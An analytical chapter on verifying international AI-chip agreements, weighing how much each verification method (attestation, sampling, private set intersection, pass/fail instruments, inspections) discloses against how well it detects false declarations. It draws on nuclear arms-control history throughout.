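The committed declaration of 100,000 chips reveals almost nothing. The verifier sees a 32-byte root and learns from the cap proof that the total is at most 120,000. Every anchor discloses more, because it works by giving an outsider information about real machines. A declarant can often reduce this disclosure, but usually only by accepting weaker evidence or trusting someone new.

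### What each anchor discloses

| Anchor | What it discloses | To whom | How often | Can the parties reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Chip's identity and model, driver and firmware versions | Verifier, and the maker when the verifier queries it | At every challenge | Yes, with anonymous signatures and bulk downloads |
| Hardware fingerprints | Which enrolled chip is answering | Whoever holds the enrolment data | At enrolment and every check | Partly, if a third party holds the data |
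| Location checks | Region, and when the chip is running | Landmark operators and verifier | Continuously, if checks are regular | Partly, with fewer checks at flexible times |
| Inspections | Building layout, cooling, power supply, guards | Inspectors | At every visit | Partly, with restricted routes and pass/fail instruments |
| Supply-chain records | Purchase volumes, models and dates | Verifier | Once for old chips, then at every delivery | Largely, with private matching |

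An enemy who learned a chip's firmware version could look up its known flaws and tell which machines still had them. To prevent this, the declarant could prove in zero knowledge that the version is on an approved list. Nvidia, as the chips' maker, could probably also work out which chips a verifier was checking, and when, from the attestation queries for certificates and reference values that Gu and colleagues describe. If Nvidia published its revocations and reference values in bulk, the verifier could download them and look up entries privately.

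Location checks reveal a chip's region and, if they are frequent, its working hours. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is, and that a series of attestations may show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. If the verifier let the declarant choose the hour of each check, the declarant could hide short outages, but would also have time to bring a chip back from an undeclared site.

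Inspectors can learn a site's size without opening any records. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server, uses 1.3 kW. An inspector who saw from the rating plates on a cooling plant that it could remove 52 MW of heat would know that the hall was built for about 40,000 chips. The layout would also show an attacker which pumps or transformers to hit.

Purchase records show how fast a declarant is expanding. The sellers already know this, so checking the declaration against their records mainly reveals it to the verifier. A rival state that saw an order for 20,000 chips might guess that a large training run was a few months away.

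A disclosure that looks harmless alone may reveal more when combined with other information. Daley warns that a verifier could compare even a narrow compliance report with power use, satellite images, hiring and supply-chain movements. The verifier could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI, so a declarant has to consider what future systems might infer.

### What a random sample reveals

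If the declarant fully opens 149 random records, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a declaration in which 2% of the records are false. But each opened record also names a site. If a share *p* of the chips is at one site, the site's share of a sample of *n* records will vary around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the verifier learns the share to within a margin of

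$$m=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Site 1 holds 40% of the chips, so a sample of 149 gives

$$m=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{149}}\approx 0.079,$$

or about 8 percentage points. With 2,995 records, enough to catch a declaration in which 0.1% are false, the margin falls to 1.8 points.

The sample also reveals roughly how many chips there are, which the cap proof was designed to hide. If 195 places are drawn to get 149 chips and the other 46 hold dummy records, the verifier can infer that roughly 76% of the tree's 131,072 places hold chips.

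| Records opened | Share of false records caught with 95% probability | Margin on Site 1's share | Margin on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 2% | 7.9 points | 7,800 chips |
| 299 | 1% | 5.6 points | 5,500 chips |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.8 points | 1,700 chips |

The declarant could keep the total secret by drawing only from real records and proving in zero knowledge that it had applied the agreed random number correctly to its hidden list, but the opened records would still show how the chips were divided between sites.

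Detection and disclosure grow at different rates. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*f* records, where *f* is the false share, so the margin is roughly

$$m\approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)f}{3}}.$$

The verifier needs 20 times as many records to catch a fraud one-twentieth the size, but the extra records make its estimate of the site's share only about 4.5 times as precise. Much of the disclosure therefore comes with the first few hundred records. Disclosure also accumulates over repeated samples. If the declarant opened a fresh sample of 149 records every month, the verifier would have 1,788 after a year and would know Site 1's share to within 2.3 percentage points, provided the share had not changed.

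### Fixed quotas for each site

Inspectors could instead open the same number of records at every site, for example 37 at each of the four, or 148 in total. The mix of sites in the sample would then not reveal their relative sizes. The declarant would need a separate tree for each site, padded to a standard size, and the same hidden method of drawing real records.

Quotas change the chance of detection, because 37 checks cover a small site better than a large one. The 95% chance from a random sample of 149 is the same wherever the 2,000 replicas are, but with quotas it depends on the site:

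| Site with all 2,000 replicas | Chips declared there | False share at the site | Chance of detection with 37 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 40,000 | 5% | 85% |
| Site 2 | 30,000 | 6.7% | 92% |
| Site 3 | 20,000 | 10% | 98% |
| Site 4 | 10,000 | 20% | Over 99.9% |

A declarant that knew the quotas would put its replicas at Site 1. Inspectors would need 59 records per site, or 236 in all, to have a 95% chance of catching them there. But inspectors could choose 59 only if they knew the largest site held 40,000 chips, which the quotas are supposed to hide. The declarant could instead prove in zero knowledge that no site holds more than 50,000 chips. The quota would then rise to 74 per site, or 296 in all, about twice as many as a simple random sample would need.

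Quotas still reveal that there are four sites. They also hide little from inspectors walking through the halls, unless the declarant controls what the inspectors see on the way to the chosen racks.

### Opening only part of a record

A verifier can challenge a chip remotely without knowing where it is. If the declarant hashes each field separately, using a different salt for each, before combining them into a leaf, it can reveal the chip's model and key hash while keeping the site and rack position hidden.

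Suppose the verifier challenges 3,000 chips this way and sends inspectors to 149 others. It learns the mix of chip models to within about 2 percentage points, but Site 1's share only to within 8. It also has a 95% chance of catching a declaration in which 0.1% of the records describe invented chips. It has less protection against replicas, which only the 149 visits would expose.

Opening only part of a declaration still identifies the chip. A verifier with access to Nvidia's sales records could use the chip's certificate to find out which company bought the chip and when.

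### Signatures that hide which chip answered

In a group signature scheme, the maker gives each chip its own secret key but publishes a single public key for the whole group, such as all chips of one model. Anyone can check that a chip in the group signed a nonce, but can't tell which one. Security chips in ordinary PCs have supported a variant called direct anonymous attestation since the 2000s. Nvidia's attestation uses a separate certificate for each chip, so its chips would need new keys and firmware, or perhaps a new design, to support group signatures.

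Anonymity makes it harder to count chips, because one chip could answer 149 challenges and pass for 149 chips. To prevent this, each signature can include a tag computed from the chip's secret key *k* and the name of the current round:

$$t=F(k,\text{round}).$$

A chip that answers twice in the same round produces the same tag both times, so the verifier detects the duplicate. The chip's tag changes each round, so the verifier cannot track it over time. The declarant can also prove in zero knowledge that the signing key matches a record in the committed list, without revealing which record.

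The verifier still learns each chip's model, when it responded and how many different chips took part. If the verifier times the responses, it also learns the chips' region. Some group signature schemes let a manager identify the signer. If Nvidia had that power, a Chinese declarant would have no useful anonymity from the United States. Without a manager, however, a key stolen from a chip would be harder to trace and revoke.

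### Matching lists privately

Private set intersection lets a maker and a declarant find out how many chips their lists share without exchanging the lists.

In one version, the maker has a secret number *a* and the declarant has a secret number *b*. A public function *h* turns each chip identifier into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from a power to the exponent. The two parties then proceed as follows:

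1. The maker computes *h*(*x*)<sup>*a*</sup> for each chip it delivered, and the declarant computes *h*(*y*)<sup>*b*</sup> for each chip it has declared, exported or scrapped.
2. They exchange these values.
3. Each raises the values it received to its own secret power and shuffles them.
4. They compare the two shuffled lists and count the matches.

This works because

$$\big(h(x)^a\big)^b=\big(h(y)^b\big)^a$$

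when *x* and *y* are the same identifier, and the two sides almost certainly differ otherwise. In the running example, the makers' list has 135,000 chips and the declarant's has 104,000, including exports and scrap. The parties would find 104,000 matches and 31,000 deliveries left over, but would not learn from the comparison which chips those were.

They would learn the lengths of both lists, and therefore the purchase volume. Slower forms of secure computation can hide this too, and reveal only whether the number left over exceeds an agreed limit.

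A dishonest party could use the procedure to spy. If a maker entered a single identifier, the result would show whether the declarant had that chip. Both parties should therefore commit to their lists beforehand and prove that they used those lists, and the agreement should limit how often they can repeat the match. The declarant also loses privacy when chips are missing, because it has to identify them to explain the discrepancy. An honest declarant with 1,000 record-keeping errors would have to disclose details of 1,000 chips.

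### Inspectors bound to secrecy

An independent inspectorate could see everything and report only whether the declarant had complied. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that this would in principle avoid the conflict between openness and security. It would work only if both sides trusted the inspectors to report violations and to keep everything else secret, including from spies within the inspectorate.

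The United Nations inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show how such trust can fail. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam himself, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

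A secrecy oath would not have solved this problem, because some team members were working for someone else. A chip inspectorate could limit the damage by giving each inspector only the records for that day's racks and keeping its files inside the inspected country. Daley would also let the inspected state audit what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

### Staged visits and limited access

An agreement could open one site in the first year and the others later. This doesn't reduce the eventual disclosure, but it limits what a state has revealed if the agreement collapses. Some secrets lose value with time, since a three-year-old record of rack positions may describe hardware the owner has replaced. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles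 before inspections of long-range ones.

The disadvantage is that fraud can continue at sites not yet open to inspectors. If inspectors visited only Site 4 in the first year, they would see a tenth of the declared chips and none of the 2,000 replicas. The declarant should at least commit to records for all four sites at the start, so that it cannot rewrite the records for sites inspected later.

Hosts can also restrict what inspectors see within a site by covering equipment, fixing the route and banning cameras. A US government experiment in 1967, Field Test FT-34, measured how such limits affect an inspection. American inspectors, nearly all of them serving officers, played the role of foreign inspectors watching the dismantling of nuclear weapons. They examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes and had to say which were real.

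| What inspectors could do with the weapons | Classified facts exposed during the whole exercise | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh and measure the outside | 34 | 48% |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 41 | 68% |
| Also take photographs and more detailed radiation readings | 60 | 75% |
| Also study X-rays | 112 | 80% |

At the lowest level of access, inspectors told real weapons from fakes no better than if they had called every weapon real, which would have been right 56% of the time. The next level exposed only seven more secrets and raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the highest level exposed another 52 secrets and added just five points. The hosts did not try to hide classified features, and a host that did would have exposed fewer secrets.

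The figures for AI chips would differ, but giving inspectors more access may bring similarly diminishing returns. Inspectors who could switch on a server and challenge its chips would detect most replicas. If they could also photograph the cabling and cooling, they would learn much more about the site but gain little further evidence that the chips were real.

### Instruments that show only pass or fail

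Nuclear negotiators tried to avoid this trade-off with a device called an information barrier. The UK government (2010) says the simplest form takes data from a measuring instrument, compares them with agreed criteria and gives a pass/fail result. The inspector never sees the measurement. Britain was then developing one with Norway, the first time a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons had tried to work together on this kind of research.

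The best-known attempt to use one was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons, but found that every available method of measurement could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on three yes-or-no tests:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is at most 0.1, which is typical of weapons material.
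- The mass exceeds an agreed minimum.

The inspectors also have to trust the device. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, a Los Alamos paper, argues that the measuring system should be unclassified so that all parties can study its full design, even though the data inside it may be secret. The Trilateral Initiative never settled how inspectors would confirm that nobody had altered the equipment.

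Engineers have built and demonstrated working prototypes of information barriers, including one in 2009, years after the initiative had ended. But no treaty has yet used an information barrier to check warheads. The three tests would have accepted any sufficiently large piece of weapons-grade plutonium, whether or not it came from a warhead. The parties accepted this limit because identifying warheads would have put more secrets at risk.

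Newer warhead inspection designs try to keep secrets out of the instrument. R&D World describes CONFIDANTE, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to confirm warheads. Some earlier methods needed an instrument already loaded with sensitive information about a genuine warhead. CONFIDANTE lets inspectors take the measurement in real time without access to the design data.

For AI chips, a sealed box could receive the opened record, send the nonce, check the signature and time a computing task. It would then show only a green or red light, so the inspector would not see the chip's key, model or firmware version. Nobody appears to have built such a box. It would need only ordinary computing parts, but both sides would have to trust them.

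Even pass/fail answers can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. Suppose a device reports whether a declarant has at least a given number of chips. An inspector could find any total from 0 to 131,071 in 17 questions by halving the range each time. The parties therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors ask them.

### Does someone always have to look?

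Some person or device must observe the hardware, because the committed data would look the same whether or not the chips existed. This might mean that a declarant can narrow the disclosure or move it to someone else, but never remove it.

This is true of the observer but not necessarily of the verifier. The observer could be a device at Site 2 that both sides trust completely. It would hold all the site's records, challenge every chip and report only whether every record is true. If the answer is yes, the verifier, here a rival government, learns nothing beyond what the declarant has already claimed.

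In practice, neither the secrets nor the result would be more secure than the device. During FT-34, the hosts tampered with laboratory tests 187 times and the inspectors noticed seven. The verifier would also want people to install the device and check that nobody moved it, and those people would learn at least where the site was. A chip that attests to its own identity avoids a visit, but then both sides have to trust the chip's maker.

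Cryptography and good instruments could in principle let a verifier check that a declaration is correct while learning only a single answer, with the rest of the information held in a trusted machine. Checking that the declaration is complete is harder. To confirm that a military base has no AI chips, a person or instrument has to examine the base and will see whatever else is there. A pass/fail detector might help, but a switched-off chip gives off nothing comparable to plutonium's distinctive radiation. The most damaging disclosures may therefore come from inspecting places that have nothing to do with AI.

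### When would the loss stop an agreement?

Coe and Vaynman describe a bargain between a state that might secretly build weapons and a rival that monitors it. Closer monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but can also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a war or an arms race. If *τ* is the probability that monitoring will detect a violation, an agreement requires

$$\tau_{\min}\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}.$$

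If the level of monitoring is below *τ*<sub>min</sub>, a state gains more by cheating than by complying. If it is above *τ*<sub>max</sub>, the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. When *τ*<sub>min</sub> is higher than *τ*<sub>max</sub>, no level of monitoring will satisfy both sides.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This assumes that enough access can make detection almost certain. For chips, that could require searches of almost any building in the country, so the assumption may hold only in theory.

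Coe and Vaynman support the model with historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, and the powers failed to agree on them. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same access to its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

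These cases show that governments took the trade-off seriously and that better procedures sometimes eased it, but not how often it was the decisive obstacle. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and Iraq could have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, but one case cannot rule out other causes. In a related example, Perry and Zhukov note that past treaties counted missiles and bombers rather than warheads because checking warheads directly would have required access that nuclear states were unwilling to give.

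Having to disclose the addresses of commercial data centres would probably not stop an agreement on AI chips. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites. Companies would worry more about their models, data and customers, which a check of the chips' identities doesn't need to expose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting verification to large-scale computing, which would spare small users from disclosing anything.

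Chips that do secret work are a bigger obstacle. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector counting its chips might learn how quickly a state could mobilise computing power in a crisis. That lowers *τ*<sub>max</sub>. At the same time, a verifier who believed that 30,000 hidden chips could produce a decisive advantage would insist on finding even a small secret site, which would raise *τ*<sub>min</sub>.

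Daley also describes how fear of spying and demands for monitoring can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Similar arguments contributed to the failure of talks on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, although neither number came from a technical calculation.

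Confidentiality will not always be the deciding factor. Daley thinks a state that expects a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to join a scheme that warned its rival, even if the scheme revealed nothing else, because the warning would weaken its lead. In a book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, caused by a change of leader or social unrest, can also make agreements possible. Rivals that expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

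Exempting military sites from monitoring would be riskier in a deal on chips than in a nuclear agreement. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend this as a reasonable compromise, because imperfect monitoring can still be enough to support a deal. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and specialised, so monitoring them can make cheating difficult even if the bases stay closed. But AI chips can work in any building with enough power and cooling, and all 32,000 chips at the fifth site could fit inside one exempt base.
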